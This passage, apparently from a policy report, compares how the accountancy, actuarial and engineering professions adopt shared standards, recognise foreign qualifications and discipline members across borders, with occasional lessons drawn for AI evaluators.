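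ISSA 5000, like the IAASB's general assurance standard, accepts other ethics and quality rules if they are "at least as demanding" as the accountants' own, as IAASB and IESBA's *ISSA 5000 and IESSA* explains. This is sensible because a certification company may already have good rules, but someone has to compare them with the accountants' rules.

Both standards take effect for reporting periods that begin on or after 15 December 2026. For a company whose financial year starts in January, they will first cover the 2027 report, published in 2028. The rules on assurance work done at a company's suppliers and customers take effect in July 2028. Firms may apply the standards early, but there is no substantial record yet of how non-accountants behave under them.

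Adoption so far has gone mainly through the accountants' usual channels. IESBA, with help from national standard setters and regional accountancy organisations, keeps a list of the jurisdictions that have adopted IESSA or a local equivalent, last updated in June 2026. Some professional bodies have adopted it for their own members. ACCA's *Code of Ethics and Conduct* adopts the whole international code unaltered, including the new part, and SAICA, the South African accountancy institute, has consulted on adding it to its code. But an accountancy institute's rules bind only its members, and most of the engineers and certifiers for whom IESBA wrote the new part don't belong to one.

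Nobody automatically enforces the standards on practitioners outside the auditing profession. A registered auditor in South Africa who breaks the national code may face an investigation and charges under the auditing law, according to IRBA (2024). An environmental consultant who isn't a registered auditor can't face those charges. The same rules would bind her only if the country made them a condition of doing the work or an accreditor made them a condition of its approval.

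As soon as ISSA 5000 came out, IFAC called it "absolutely critical" that regulators hold non-accountants who claim to use the standard to the same oversight and requirements as accountants. IFAC has a commercial reason to want this, because its members compete with non-accountants for work, but its argument is still good. If two reports cite the same standard and only one author can lose her licence for ignoring it, a reader cannot tell from the citation how far to trust it.

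ISC2, an association that certifies individual cybersecurity practitioners worldwide, introduced a global Code of Professional Conduct in 2026. Milburn (2026) reported in *ISC2 launch a global code of conduct for cybersecurity professionals* that nearly 1,400 professionals contributed to it and that ISC2's board approved it. One half covers ethics, including integrity, confidentiality and public safety, and the other covers professional conduct, including competence and reporting concerns.

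ISC2 has no national bodies between it and its members, so its code needs no country-by-country adoption and no country can be left using an outdated translation. But it has no legal power over anyone, and its harshest penalty is withdrawing its own certificate, which matters only as far as employers ask for it. Milburn doesn't list independence from clients among the code's topics. Many cybersecurity specialists work for the organisation they protect, so they may need such rules less than auditors do. AI evaluators, however, must have them. Founding an association like ISC2 would be quicker for evaluators than building national bodies first, but they would have to take the independence rules from the accountants and add their own on access to models.

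## How do actuaries and engineers recognise each other's qualifications?

The accountants' federation mostly works on getting every country to adopt the same rules. Actuaries and engineers have put more effort into deciding how to treat professionals who move between countries. Suppose a Malaysian graduate wants to design bridges in Texas, where the authorities have never inspected her university. They could ignore her degree and make her start again, or take it on trust. Both professions have looked for something in between, in which national bodies check each other in advance so that nobody has to investigate every newcomer. The actuarial bodies do this mostly by reviewing documents, while the engineering bodies send observers.

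### How an actuarial association gets in

A full member of the International Actuarial Association (IAA) must have at least five members, have existed for at least three years, have a code of conduct and a discipline process, and meet the syllabus requirement. If it adopts standards of practice, it must also have a formal process for them.

An association that has existed for only one year can join as an associate member. It gets no vote, but the IAA's committees help it draft the documents it will need for full membership.

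The minimum size is low enough to admit the Colombian association, which has ten members with an actuarial credential. The American Casualty Actuarial Society, also a full member, has 10,785. Larger associations get more votes in the council, but not in proportion to their size. Under the International Actuarial Association's *Statutes*, the Colombian association has one vote and the American society has eight.

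The International Actuarial Association's *Process for Consideration of a Membership Application* (2017) describes how reviewers assess an applicant. The secretariat first checks that the documents are complete. It then asks any IAA members in the same country what they think of the applicant. Those members know the local profession best, but they may be the applicant's competitors. If no member knows the applicant, the secretariat asks the applicant for a recommendation from a local regulator, and may talk to actuaries who work in the country.

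Typically, two members of the membership committee then assess the application. The education committee compares the applicant's syllabus with the common one. If the committees find gaps, they try to resolve them with the applicant before the full membership committee decides whether the applicant meets the criteria. Council members have 30 days to object. If one does, the applicant learns of the objection before the meeting and can reply there. The council then votes, and the applicant needs two-thirds of the votes cast.

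The procedure doesn't mention a visit, so the reviewers can confirm that an association has written rules for handling complaints, but they will find it harder to learn whether anybody has ever used them. This gap matters in a body with ten members who all know each other.

### Does the IAA check again?

An association could have a sound discipline process on the day it joins and neglect it afterwards. The public directory of the International Actuarial Association offers a clue to how closely the IAA watches for this. Each entry gives a finding on the association's code, discipline process and education, normally "Meets Requirements", and most findings have a date. These are the dates for the first 25 associations in the alphabetical list:

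| Date of the finding | Code of conduct | Discipline process | Education |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 or later | 8 | 3 | 2 |
| 2010 to 2019 | 8 | 6 | 18 |
| Before 2010 | 5 | 10 | 3 |
| No date | 4 | 6 | 2 |

The IAA re-examines some members. The Caribbean association joined in 1998, and the findings on its code and discipline process are from November 2025. But the dates don't suggest a regular cycle. The findings on the Austrian and Catalan associations' discipline processes still date from March 1996. Six of the 25 codes have a finding from 2021, and none has one from 2018 to 2020 or from 2022 to 2024, so the IAA probably reviews codes in occasional batches or when something changes.

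An old date may be harmless. If the IAA rechecks a discipline process only when an association rewrites it, a process unchanged since 1998 would keep its 1998 date and might still meet every requirement. Outsiders, however, cannot tell whether a date is old for this reason or because of neglect.

Some of the exact dates are also doubtful. Sri Lanka's association joined on 3 November 2017, according to the directory, but its findings are dated 11 March 2017, so somebody probably swapped the day and the month. Seven of the education findings are dated 1 January 2013, probably to record only the year. The years are likely to be right, and they are enough to show that the check on discipline, the condition that matters most to the public, tends to be the oldest.

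The IAA's statutes also contain a principle of subsidiarity, under which it does not intervene in matters at the level of its member associations unless one of them asks it to. It could hardly, then, send inspectors to read an association's complaint files without the association's permission.

### A common syllabus and model standards

The syllabus is the closest thing in the IAA's rules to a shared qualification. It sets out what every fully qualified actuary should have learned, including statistics, finance, risk modelling and professional conduct. Each association may teach this however it likes. The British and American bodies run their own exams, while several in continental Europe rely largely on university courses. An employer who sees that a candidate is a full member of an IAA association therefore knows roughly which subjects she has studied, but not how hard her exams were.

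The IAA treats technical work more loosely. It publishes model rules, the International Standards of Actuarial Practice, on matters such as documenting a calculation or valuing a social security scheme. The council adopts each standard by a four-fifths majority, but it applies to an actuary only if her own association or regulator also adopts it, or if she claims to have followed it.

The accountants' federation expects its members to work for the adoption of its standards, even where a ministry has the power to adopt them. The IAA doesn't make adoption a condition of membership, and an association can join without issuing any standards. Of the same 25 associations, 11 have an approved process for adopting standards, 13 issue none and one entry omits the question. Actuaries whose association issues no standards may still have to follow some. In the United States, for example, a separate Actuarial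 Standards Board writes them for the members of several associations, including the Casualty Actuarial Society.

The IAA would find it hard to tighten its conditions for full membership, because changing them also takes four-fifths of the votes cast. Associations with just over a fifth of the votes can therefore block a stricter rule, and those that would fail it have good reason to do so. For instance, a requirement to inspect discipline processes every few years would need votes from many associations whose processes nobody has looked at for a long time.

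### Recognising individual actuaries

Actuarial associations make separate agreements to recognise each other's members, because IAA membership doesn't give an actuary the right to join an association abroad. The main agreement in Europe is run by the Actuarial Association of Europe (AAE), a regional federation. It lets a qualified actuary who moves to another member country join the association there without taking its full set of exams. The host association may still ask for local experience, because pension law, for example, differs between countries.

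The Actuarial Association of Europe (AAE) normally expects its full members to sign the agreement. The *AAE Internal Regulations* (2026) list valid reasons for not signing, including a law or court order that prevents it, a serious event outside the association's control, or one of the transitional arrangements that members agreed in 2021. The AAE can also accept other reasons. The first penalty for misconduct is suspension, which stops an association from sending delegates to the general assembly but leaves its other rights and duties in place, and its membership ends only on termination.

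Recognition can also be limited by law, because some countries legislate who may call themselves an actuary or sign certain reports. Private associations cannot override those laws by agreement, even if they accept each other's exams.

Actuaries also share a specialist credential, the Chartered Enterprise Risk Actuary (CERA; the A stands for Analyst in America), which covers the risks of a whole company rather than a single insurance fund. The American Society of Actuaries created it, and in 2009 more than a dozen actuarial bodies from several continents signed a treaty to award it jointly. Each body sets its own exams and awards the credential to its own members, but the other parties must first approve its teaching against a common list of what a holder should know. Employers in different countries can therefore look for the same credential.

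Mutual recognition under the European agreement means comparing full qualifications that differ because each country built its own over a century or more. CERA was a new credential, so the bodies could avoid this problem by agreeing on its content before any of them had an existing version to defend. The drawback is that CERA carries little legal weight. Employers may value it, but most of the work it covers is open to anyone.

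### How the Washington Accord admits a country

Engineers began by recognising each other's degrees. In many countries, an accreditor visits universities and decides whether a particular programme, such as a civil engineering degree, prepares students well enough to become professional engineers. Under the Washington Accord, each accreditor accepts the others' decisions, so a British accreditor doesn't have to visit Malaysia to assess a degree there. The accord has 25 full signatories and 7 provisional ones, according to the International Engineering Alliance.

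The International Engineering Alliance's *Educational Accords* (2023), the rulebook for the accord and its two sister agreements, requires a body that wants to join to be the acknowledged authority for accreditation in its country and independent of the universities it assesses.

To get provisional status, an applicant needs nominations from two existing signatories that have each seen it at work, and it pays their reasonable costs. All the signatories can send written questions, and the applicant must then appear in person at the annual meeting. If two-thirds of the signatories agree, it gets provisional status, normally for four years, and two-thirds can extend this by two years at a time. This means the signatories accept that the applicant's system looks similar in concept to theirs, but they don't yet have to accept its degrees. An applicant that belongs to none of the sister agreements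 also gets a mentor, usually one of the bodies that nominated it.

An applicant for full membership writes a report on itself, including a list of the gaps between its own criteria and the common ones. Once two-thirds of the signatories have voted to go ahead, three assessors visit. None of them may come from a body that nominated or mentored the applicant. They normally accompany inspections of at least four degree programmes at two or more universities, and they watch a meeting at which the applicant makes its final decisions. Every existing signatory must then agree to admit the applicant.

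This veto becomes more of a burden as the membership grows. The Sydney Accord of 2001, which covers engineering technologists, has a softer rule that allows one dissenting vote when there are 6 to 15 signatories and two when there are 16 to 25.

The Washington Accord's signatories turn some applicants away. Nigeria's engineering regulator, COREN, applied in 2019 and did not get enough votes even for provisional status. According to *Nigeria's COREN Now Provisional Signatory Washington Accord*, it then ran workshops for 545 trainers and trained 307 programme evaluators before the signatories granted it that status.

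India's case is more troubling. It became a provisional signatory in 2007, and two years later there were reports of bribery in its accreditation process. NSPE's *India, Sri Lanka Join Washington Accord* explains that the other signatories considered India for full membership only after it had changed the process and set up an independent National Board of Accreditation in 2010. India joined in 2014, but its membership still covers only degrees from institutions in the board's top tier. The Philippines joined in 2023 under a similar limit.

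The long wait suggests that the signatories took the problem seriously. But the 2007 check either missed the bribery or came before it. A visiting assessor can see whether inspectors ask sensible questions in a laboratory, but is unlikely to see a bribe.

### What counts as an equivalent degree

The signatories recognise degrees that are substantially equivalent rather than identical. Under the rulebook, individual outcomes may differ as long as they "taken cumulatively achieve the same overall outcome". For example, one university might teach statistics as a separate course and another within its laboratory classes, and both degrees could qualify provided that their graduates can analyse data.

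To judge the results, the signatories use a list of eleven graduate attributes, which describe what a new engineer should be able to do:

| Attribute | What the graduate can do |
|---|---|
| Engineering knowledge | Apply mathematics, science and a specialism to complex problems |
| Problem analysis | Define a complex problem and reach conclusions from first principles |
| Design | Create solutions that allow for safety, lifetime cost and the environment |
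| Investigation | Design experiments and interpret the data |
| Tool usage | Choose suitable tools and know their limits |
| The engineer and the world | Judge the effects of her work on society and the environment |
| Ethics | Follow professional ethics and the law |
| Teamwork | Work as a member or leader of a varied team |
| Communication | Write clear reports and explain work to engineers and the public |
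| Project management and finance | Manage a project and its budget |
| Lifelong learning | Keep learning and adapt to new technology |

The list is a reference for comparing systems, and each accreditor writes its own criteria. This makes it easier for countries with different traditions to join, but it also leaves a lot to the assessors' judgement, because a table can't specify how well a student in Lima has to investigate a problem to match one in Dublin.

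Engineers still find substantial equivalence hard to define. Delegates at the alliance's 2025 meeting in Mérida, Mexico, spent an hour and a half discussing its definition in small groups, according to a Japanese delegate's report (神田 (2025), in *IEAM2025 (International Engineering Alliance Meetings 2025) 概要報告*). The accord was then 36 years old and had worked for decades without a precise definition, which may reassure other professions that can't write one either.

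### The review every six years

After admission, a signatory faces a full review at least every six years. It must report any substantial change to its criteria or procedures between reviews, and the other signatories can then bring the next review forward.

Three reviewers from three different signatories carry out the review. The secretariat tries to choose people who have had little to do with the body being reviewed, and the body can object to a reviewer. The reviewers join visits to universities, and at least one of them watches the meeting at which the body decides which programmes pass. A body can also choose a continuous review, in which the reviewers sit on its own inspection panels for at least three visits over the six years. That saves travel, but the reviewers then help to make the decisions they are supposed to judge.

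The reviewers send their report to all the signatories, which then choose one of three outcomes:

- They accept the body's system for another six years.
- They accept it for up to two years, and the body has six months to show that it is fixing the problems.
- They downgrade the body at once to conditional status for up to two years.

A clean pass and a downgrade each need support from two-thirds of the signatories. If neither gets enough votes, the body receives the middle result. This means a body can't get a six-year clean pass just because the others are reluctant to vote against it, and a hostile group needs two-thirds of the votes to downgrade it.

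A body with conditional status loses its vote, and students who graduate during that period are not recognised under the accord, though earlier graduates keep their recognition. If the body recovers, the other members decide whether to restore the rights of the students who graduated in between. If it doesn't, they can extend the conditional period by up to two years or return the body to provisional status. This puts real pressure on the accreditor, but it is hard on final-year students, who can lose recognition because of their accreditor's failings.

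A separate process covers a body that neglects its other duties, such as taking part in meetings or promoting the recognition of foreign degrees. If two-thirds of the other signatories think it is failing, they can give it a year to improve and then remove it.

The weakness of peer review is that members review each other, so a body that writes a harsh report on a colleague may expect one in return. The 2025 results from the engineers' agreements on working professionals, which use the same kind of review, suggest that this doesn't always stop them. 神田 reports that Australia and Japan got six years and New Zealand only two, even though the alliance's secretary comes from the New Zealand body, which also chairs one of the two agreements under which the review took place. One poor result for an insider can't prove that reviewers are generally tough, but it would have been unlikely if members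 only exchanged favours.

### From a degree to a licence

A new graduate of an accredited engineering programme may know all the theory of bridges but never have been responsible for one. The International Engineering Alliance's four competence agreements deal with experienced practitioners. According to the alliance's *Competence Agreements* (2025), the agreements' members want a shared understanding of what makes someone competent to practise independently.

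The two largest agreements cover professional engineers. In June 2025, the International Professional Engineers Agreement had 15 full and 4 provisional members, and the APEC Engineer Agreement, for the Asia-Pacific region, had 14 full and 2 provisional members. Each member assesses engineers in its own country and enters those who pass on a register. To pass, engineers have usually needed an accredited degree or its equivalent, seven years of experience including two in charge of significant work, and continued training.

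神田 reports over 32,000 people on the international register, which allows them to call themselves International Professional Engineers, and 33,163 on the APEC register. Many are probably on both. These numbers are small for a profession with millions of members, and three jurisdictions account for 85% of the international register. Most engineers never work abroad, or they work for a firm whose local staff sign the drawings, so they may see little reason to register.

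Under the International Engineering Alliance's *International Professional Engineer's Agreement*, two-thirds of the full members must agree to remove a member. If an engineer's national body leaves, she keeps any benefit that another member has already granted her. The Washington Accord has a similar protection.

Neither kind of agreement includes a licence. The Washington Accord commits each signatory only to make "every reasonable effort" to get the licensing bodies in its country to accept the others' degrees, although MBIE describes graduates as having the same rights to registration or licensing as local ones. The commitment is limited because the accreditor often doesn't issue the licences. The accountants' federation asks its members for a similar commitment, best endeavors, for the same reason. If another signatory complains, the accreditor has to show what it did to persuade the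 licensing body, but not that it succeeded.

Suppose the Malaysian bridge engineer moves to Britain before going to Texas. Malaysia signed the Washington Accord in 2009, so Britain accepts her accredited degree as the academic part of a professional qualification. After some years of work she passes a full professional review, becomes a Chartered Engineer and joins the international register.

She can then use an agreement signed in August 2024 by the Engineering Council, which regulates the profession in Britain, and NCEES, the council of American state licensing boards. The Engineering Council's *Mutual Recognition Agreement* explains the procedure. Chartered Engineers who hold the international title don't have to take the two American licensing exams. She sends NCEES her degree certificates, work history and five references, and NCEES passes her file to the Texas board for $100.

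She still has no licence, because sending the file doesn't count as an application. The state decides whether to license her, and the Texas board has its own form and fees. It also asks for a US Social Security number, which someone who hasn't moved to the country yet may not have.

An engineer who wanted to work in California might have had to wait. The Engineering Council listed 14 participating boards as ready to take applications and another 14, including California's, as still changing their rules. It expected the second group to be ready during 2026. So two years after the agreement was signed, which group a board was in could matter more to an engineer than her qualifications.

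The agreement also excludes any Chartered Engineer who got the British title through a similar agreement with a third country instead of through the full British review. Without this rule, an engineer could collect titles from one country after another and arrive in Texas without any examiner ever having looked at her work.

American engineers who want to register in Britain skip the competence assessment and interview. But the Engineering Council doesn't register people directly, so they have to join one of its licensed institutions and pay that institution's fees.

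### The two professions compared

| | What others recognise | Who checks | How often | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IAA full membership | A national actuarial association | Committee members from other associations, mostly on paper | At admission, then at irregular intervals | A vote in the council, but no right for actuaries to work abroad |
| European actuarial agreement | A qualified actuary | The association she wants to join | When she applies | Entry to that association without its full exams |
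| Washington Accord | Accredited engineering degrees | Reviewers from three other signatories, in person | At least every six years | Other accreditors accept the degrees and urge licensing bodies to do so |
| Engineers' competence agreements | An experienced engineer on a register | Her national body assesses her, and other members review that body | In 2025, members got up to six years | An easier route abroad where the host has agreed to one |

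Engineers check each other's accreditors much more thoroughly than actuaries check each other's associations, partly because they have more to check. An accreditor makes dozens of decisions that a visitor can watch, while an actuarial association with forty members may go for years without a complaint, so an IAA inspector could find no disciplinary cases to observe.

Thorough checking is also expensive. Each signatory of the accord pays for reviews of its own system and must supply trained reviewers for the others. When the members of the competence agreements revised their rules in 2025, one proposal was to put academics on the review teams. Japan's body opposed this because it lacked the resources, and the members dropped the idea. A small national body might spend more time on the reviews than on its own engineers.

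Starting the accord took mutual familiarity as well as money. Its six founders had similar traditions of engineering education, as MBIE points out, and they already knew each other's criteria and procedures well. Experience had led them to accept each other's graduates, and in 1989 they put this in writing. Accreditors from less familiar systems then joined one at a time, and each had to show its work to experienced accreditors. If AI evaluators' bodies signed a similar agreement now, they would have to judge each other before any of them had much of a record.

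## What happens to accountants, actuaries and engineers who break the rules?

Suppose an auditor approves a company's accounts without checking whether the money in its bank account exists. Her national body or a regulator has to catch her and decide on a penalty, since IFAC has no power over individual accountants. If she loses her licence, each other country has to decide whether to let her work there.

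### How a quality review might find her

IFAC's first membership obligation calls for regular inspections of audit firms. A country that inspects on a fixed cycle must review firms at least every three years if they audit public interest entities, and at least every six years if they audit only other companies. IFAC also lets a country choose firms by risk, based on past complaints or the number of important clients, or mix the two methods. A country that goes by risk isn't bound by the three- and six-year limits, but it must still review every firm with "reasonable frequency", which IFAC doesn't define.

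The reviewers are experienced accountants who must be independent of the firm and of the clients whose files they read. Two firms may not review each other. The team interviews staff, checks how the firm manages the quality of its work, and reads a sample of files. If the sample includes the company with the missing money, the reviewers should notice that nobody wrote to the bank.

They then send the firm a written report, and the firm replies with what it will change and by when. After an unsatisfactory report, the firm has to take corrective action, which can mean extra training, another review, a limit on new clients, a fine or expulsion. IFAC requires a link to disciplinary proceedings only if the failings are serious and the review system cannot correct them itself. A firm could therefore improve its procedures while the auditor who signed the accounts never faces a charge.

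The public learns little from these reviews. The body in charge publishes a yearly summary, which for confidentiality reasons "may not include detail regarding specific partners, firms, or clients". IFAC could mean that the summary can omit this detail or that it must. Either way, a company choosing an auditor cannot count on finding out which firms did badly.

Only audits of financial statements have to be open to review. IFAC encourages countries to extend reviews to other work and to publish criteria for doing so, such as how many people rely on the result. In April 2025 it tentatively planned to add compulsory checks of sustainability reports to the reviews in January 2031, about four years after the international standard for those checks takes effect. An accountancy firm could therefore test AI models for years before a reviewer examined any of that work.

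### From a complaint to a penalty

The sixth obligation covers investigation and discipline. A case can start with a complaint, for instance from a shareholder, or with reliable information from elsewhere, such as a newspaper report. IFAC sets out roughly this sequence:

1. An investigation committee collects evidence and decides whether there is a case. Anyone with a tie to the accused has to withdraw. If the committee drops a complaint, an independent reviewer must be able to look at the decision.
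2. If the accused admits the charge, or the two sides agree on a settlement, the committee can close the case without a hearing.
3. Otherwise a tribunal of accountants and outsiders hears it. Nobody who investigated the case may sit on the tribunal, and the national body may not influence the verdict.
4. The tribunal chooses a sanction, from a reprimand or a fine to suspension, loss of the professional title or expulsion. It should be the minimum needed to achieve its purpose.
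5. The accused can appeal to a panel of different people. In some countries the investigators can also appeal if they think the penalty is too lenient.

Ten of the obligation's 49 paragraphs contain some version of the phrase "if local laws permit". The phrase qualifies the powers to investigate, bring charges and impose any of the sanctions, and the duties to tell the public about a penalty and report serious crimes to the authorities. IFAC can hardly avoid it, since a private association cannot tell its members to break the law. But because of it, two countries can both follow the obligation in full while only one can expel a dishonest auditor. IFAC rates only a third of countries as having fully adopted the obligation.

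A national body must be able to discipline its individual members, but it needs power over firms only "if local laws and practices permit". Many professional bodies admit only individuals, so the auditor in the example might lose her title while the firm that gave her two days for a three-week job keeps the client. The problem is worse in AI evaluation, because the firm usually signs the contract, negotiates access to the model and decides what goes into the report.

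IFAC sets no deadline for finishing a case, and each professional body sets its own targets. Investigators may put a case on hold while a court or regulator deals with the same matter, then use the judgment. This saves work and avoids contradictory verdicts, and a regulator can often demand documents that a professional body can't. But it also means that the professional body tends to act last in the biggest scandals.

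### Who acts first?

Four large penalties of recent years all came from public authorities:

| Firm | What went wrong | Who imposed the penalty | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| EY, United States | Staff cheated in ethics exams | Securities and Exchange Commission, June 2022 | $100 million |
| EY, Germany | Audits of Wirecard | APAS, the federal audit regulator, spring 2023 | €500,000 and a two-year ban on new audits of public interest entities |
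| KPMG, Netherlands | Staff shared answers to training tests | Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, April 2024 | $25 million |
| PwC, mainland China | Audits of Evergrande | Finance ministry and securities regulator, September 2024 | 441 million yuan (about $62 million) and a six-month suspension |

At EY, 49 audit staff sent or received answer keys to the ethics exam that American accountants must pass for their licence, and hundreds more cheated in courses they needed to keep it. When the Securities and Exchange Commission asked the firm in 2019 whether it had a cheating problem, EY implied that it did not, although an employee had just reported cheating. The firm did not correct its answer.

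Similarly, in the Netherlands, hundreds of KPMG staff shared test answers between 2017 and 2022, and the firm gave the American board false information about what its managers knew. The board had jurisdiction because KPMG's Dutch firm takes part in audits of companies listed in the United States. The board also fined the firm's former head of assurance $150,000 and barred him for life. In both countries, an authority that could fine a firm millions still got a misleading answer when it relied on the firm to report on itself, and a professional body that sends out questionnaires has weaker penalties to threaten.

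Wirecard, a German payments company, collapsed in June 2020 after €1.9 billion in its accounts turned out to be missing. EY had approved the accounts for years. German law made APAS, the audit regulator, responsible for auditors of public interest entities, so the auditors' professional chamber could not decide the case. APAS took almost three years, which suggests that professional bodies are not the only ones that act slowly.

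Chinese authorities found that the main subsidiary of Evergrande, a property developer, had overstated its revenue by about 564 billion yuan in 2019 and 2020. PwC's mainland firm had approved those accounts. China's institute of accountants works under the finance ministry, which imposed part of the firm's penalty, so asking whether the profession or the state acted first makes little sense.

In all four cases, the state imposed the first public penalty. This is weaker evidence against the profession than it looks, because governments had already taken over policing the largest audits in these countries in response to earlier scandals, and cases that a professional body settles early rarely become famous. Smaller cases in which both a regulator and a professional body could act give a fairer comparison.

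Chartered Accountants Australia and New Zealand (CA ANZ) is the professional body for chartered accountants in both countries. In December 2025 it suspended Tom Seymour, the former head of PwC Australia, for four years and ordered him to pay almost A$25,000 in fines and legal fees, according to Accounting Times' *CA ANZ fines and suspends former PwC CEO in tax leaks fallout* (2025). The case arose from a scandal over the firm's use of confidential government tax plans. The government's Tax Practitioners Board had already cancelled Seymour's registration as a tax agent and barred him from reapplying for four years.

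In two other cases, CA ANZ also acted after the financial regulator, ASIC. ASIC disqualified an auditor of small private pension funds in March 2025, and CA ANZ then suspended him for five years, though the suspension ends early if ASIC lifts its ban (Partis, 2026, *CA ANZ suspends member following ASIC disqualification*). ASIC charged a former credit union chief executive in November 2024, and CA ANZ expelled him in October 2025 after a criminal conviction (Partis, 2025, *Former CA gets membership revoked following 'brazen' criminal offences*).

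In a fourth case, a colleague reported an Adelaide accountant in March 2025 over her handling of four clients' tax returns. A year later her professional body, CA ANZ, suspended her for four years and ordered her to pay A$8,530 in costs (Partis, 2026, *Adelaide CA suspended for 4 years after tax return failures*). So CA ANZ can complete its own investigation in about a year, at least when the facts are in a few tax files that a colleague hands over. Four cases from the trade press aren't a representative sample, but they fit a plausible division of labour in which the profession handles ordinary carelessness and waits for the state to act on anything larger.

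In an article partly reposted by the blog amediadragon (2025), Senator Barbara Pocock called Seymour's penalty a "wet tickle", asked what would deserve the maximum fine if this case didn't, and complained about the delay. A spokeswoman for CA ANZ replied that its by-laws let it hold members to account, that its disciplinary bodies are independent and work carefully, and that the results of regulators' cases give them important information. The last point is a fair defence of the delay, but it doesn't explain the size of the fine.

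Critics also suspect that professional bodies are lenient with people who matter to them. The bodies depend on members' subscriptions, and large firms employ many of those members. CA ANZ suspended the former head of one of the country's largest firms for four years, the same as an accountant who had mishandled four clients' returns. That might look like favouritism, but the tax board had also banned the former head for four years, so CA ANZ may simply have copied its ban. Outsiders could tell only by comparing many cases, including those that investigators dropped, which the bodies seldom publish.

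IFAC's procedure includes some protection against favouritism. Outsiders sit on the tribunal, and the professional body's governing council can't appeal against a verdict. But those rules apply only once a case reaches a tribunal, and a reluctant body has more discretion earlier, when it decides whether to investigate and how many people to assign.

### What happens to a national body that does nothing?

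IFAC lists three grounds on which its by-laws let the board suspend a national body: the body no longer meets the admission criteria, which include taking part in the compliance programme; it hasn't paid its dues; or it has brought IFAC or the profession into disrepute. In principle, a body that never disciplines anyone could be suspended on the first ground.

IFAC used these powers most visibly in 2004 and 2005. Its compliance programme began with a long questionnaire that many bodies struggled to finish. IFAC (2011) reported that it temporarily suspended 12 bodies, almost a tenth of the membership, and eventually expelled five, while another resigned. Before then it had suspended or expelled members only for unpaid dues. IFAC saw its actions as evidence that it was now willing to regulate its members, and it did give up some income by taking them.

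The offence was failing to take part. A body that filled in the form and admitted it had no proper discipline system would have kept its place. The Jamaican institute, for example, reported in 2006 that it had no full system of quality reviews, and it is still a member.

Ten years later, the sanctions still centred on paperwork. IFAC (2015) acknowledged that it had focused on getting action plans from its members and had done less to monitor whether they carried them out. It promised to look at actual progress from 2016 and did not expect to need more staff to do so. Under the new approach, a body that refused to follow IFAC's recommendations would get a warning and another year before IFAC considered suspending it. Staff would warn bodies early and repeatedly to avoid suspensions. The board has to approve a suspension, and an expulsion also needs the approval of the council, where the national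 bodies vote.

Neither document mentions a body that lost its membership for failing to discipline accountants, and IFAC has published little about sanctions since. Such a failure would be hard to prove, because IFAC relies largely on what each body reports about itself. A body that holds hearings but always acquits could truthfully describe a complete discipline system in its plan.

IFAC defends the programme as a way to encourage improvement that is "not punitive", as its compliance panel's chairman put it in 2011. This is partly reasonable. A body in a poor country may lack money or a legal mandate, and expelling it would cut it off from the training and donors that could help. IFAC would also lose its only hold over the country. But IFAC is equally lenient with a body that has the money and the mandate but prefers not to upset its members.

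There is less evidence of enforcement at the International Actuarial Association (IAA). Its *IAA Associate Membership Policy* (2022) reports that many associate members are disengaged, and that even getting them to confirm their membership and pay their dues takes considerable effort. Since then the IAA has been moving associates onto three-year terms with an agreed plan and at least one formal contact a year, and those that stay disengaged lose their membership. The policy covers engagement rather than misconduct, and it does not apply to full members. Little is published about removals of full members for any reason.

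The International Engineering Alliance has downgraded a prominent member, Britain's Engineering Council. After the 2024 annual meeting, the Alliance listed the Council as a conditional member of the Dublin Accord, the sister agreement to the Washington Accord that covers engineering technicians. The list doesn't include the reason. The Alliance says the Council remained a full member of the Washington Accord, so its professional engineers were not affected.

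Britain was one of the Washington Accord's six founders, so the case shows that engineers will act against an influential member. It also shows that a graded penalty is much easier to use. A downgraded body receives a written list of requirements within 30 days and normally reports on its progress every six months. It can ask for a new panel to reconsider the decision, but only once, at its own expense, and on grounds such as a serious factual error. IFAC can suspend or expel a member, but it has few earlier steps apart from warnings.

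The engineers are less open about complaints between members. If one signatory thinks another is neglecting its duties, for instance by not helping foreign graduates get recognition, the two must first try to resolve the matter themselves. The accord's committee may then help. If that fails, the matter can go to a session open only to signatories, according to the International Engineering Alliance. Privacy probably makes members more willing to raise awkward matters, but a graduate whose degree a foreign board has rejected cannot find out whether anyone raised her case.

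### Does a ban follow someone across a border?

International rules don't guarantee that an accountant punished by one professional body will face consequences from another. If a national body knows that a member it has punished also belongs to another professional body or is registered with a regulator, IFAC requires it to "consider informing" that organisation where the law allows. The national body can decide not to, and the other organisation doesn't have to act if it is informed.

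Other bodies therefore rely on accountants to report themselves. AIA, a British accountancy body, asks members about disciplinary proceedings elsewhere when they renew their practising certificates. AIA's *2024 Disciplinary Outcomes* (2024) records a member who had not mentioned an ongoing case at another body. That body later excluded him, and AIA then did the same from November 2024. Members who expect to be excluded have a strong reason to leave the question blank. Bodies in different countries probably miss more undeclared cases, because their staff are less likely to hear about each other's cases.

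Engineers can share an international title but not a licence. An engineer joins the international register through her national body, so if she loses her standing at home, she should lose the title as well. But if she already has a Texas licence, the state board would have to decide for itself whether to withdraw it.

Actuaries in North America have the clearest rules. In 2005 the Canadian institute and five American bodies signed an agreement (Casualty Actuarial Society, *Cross-Border Discipline Agreement*, 2005), and three Mexican bodies have since joined. The agreement's stated purpose is to spare members from several investigations of the same incident.

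Suppose an actuary in Chicago miscalculates the value of a Canadian company's pension fund in a report for a Canadian regulator. The American Academy of Actuaries' *Cross-Border Discipline Agreement* counts this as practice in Canada, even if she never leaves her office, because the place of practice depends on where the work will be used. The Canadian institute investigates under Canadian rules. If it finds that she broke them, that finding is final for the American bodies too once she has used up her appeals in Canada.

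The Canadian institute can't choose her penalty, however. If she belongs only to American bodies, each of them decides separately what to do. The institute may recommend that they consider public discipline, but it may not propose a particular sanction. The American bodies can also look into whether she breached their own code seriously enough to deserve punishment. The American Academy of Actuaries' *Professionalism and Cross-Border Practice FAQs* explains that each body applies its own standards and procedures, so an error that would end a career in Canada might lead only to a reprimand in the United States.

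The bodies share only findings that lead to public discipline. If the Canadian institute investigates an actuary and settles the matter without a public penalty, it won't pass on the documents, and her American employer's next client could hire her without being warned. This protects people cleared by investigators, but also those who receive a private reprimand.

The American Academy of Actuaries says in *Canada-U.S. Cross Border Discipline Agreement* that the agreement "has rarely been used", so it's hard to know how well it works. Perhaps few actuaries misbehave across the border, or clients don't know where to complain. The agreement also joins only a handful of bodies in three neighbouring countries with close economic ties, which is about the easiest setting for such an agreement.

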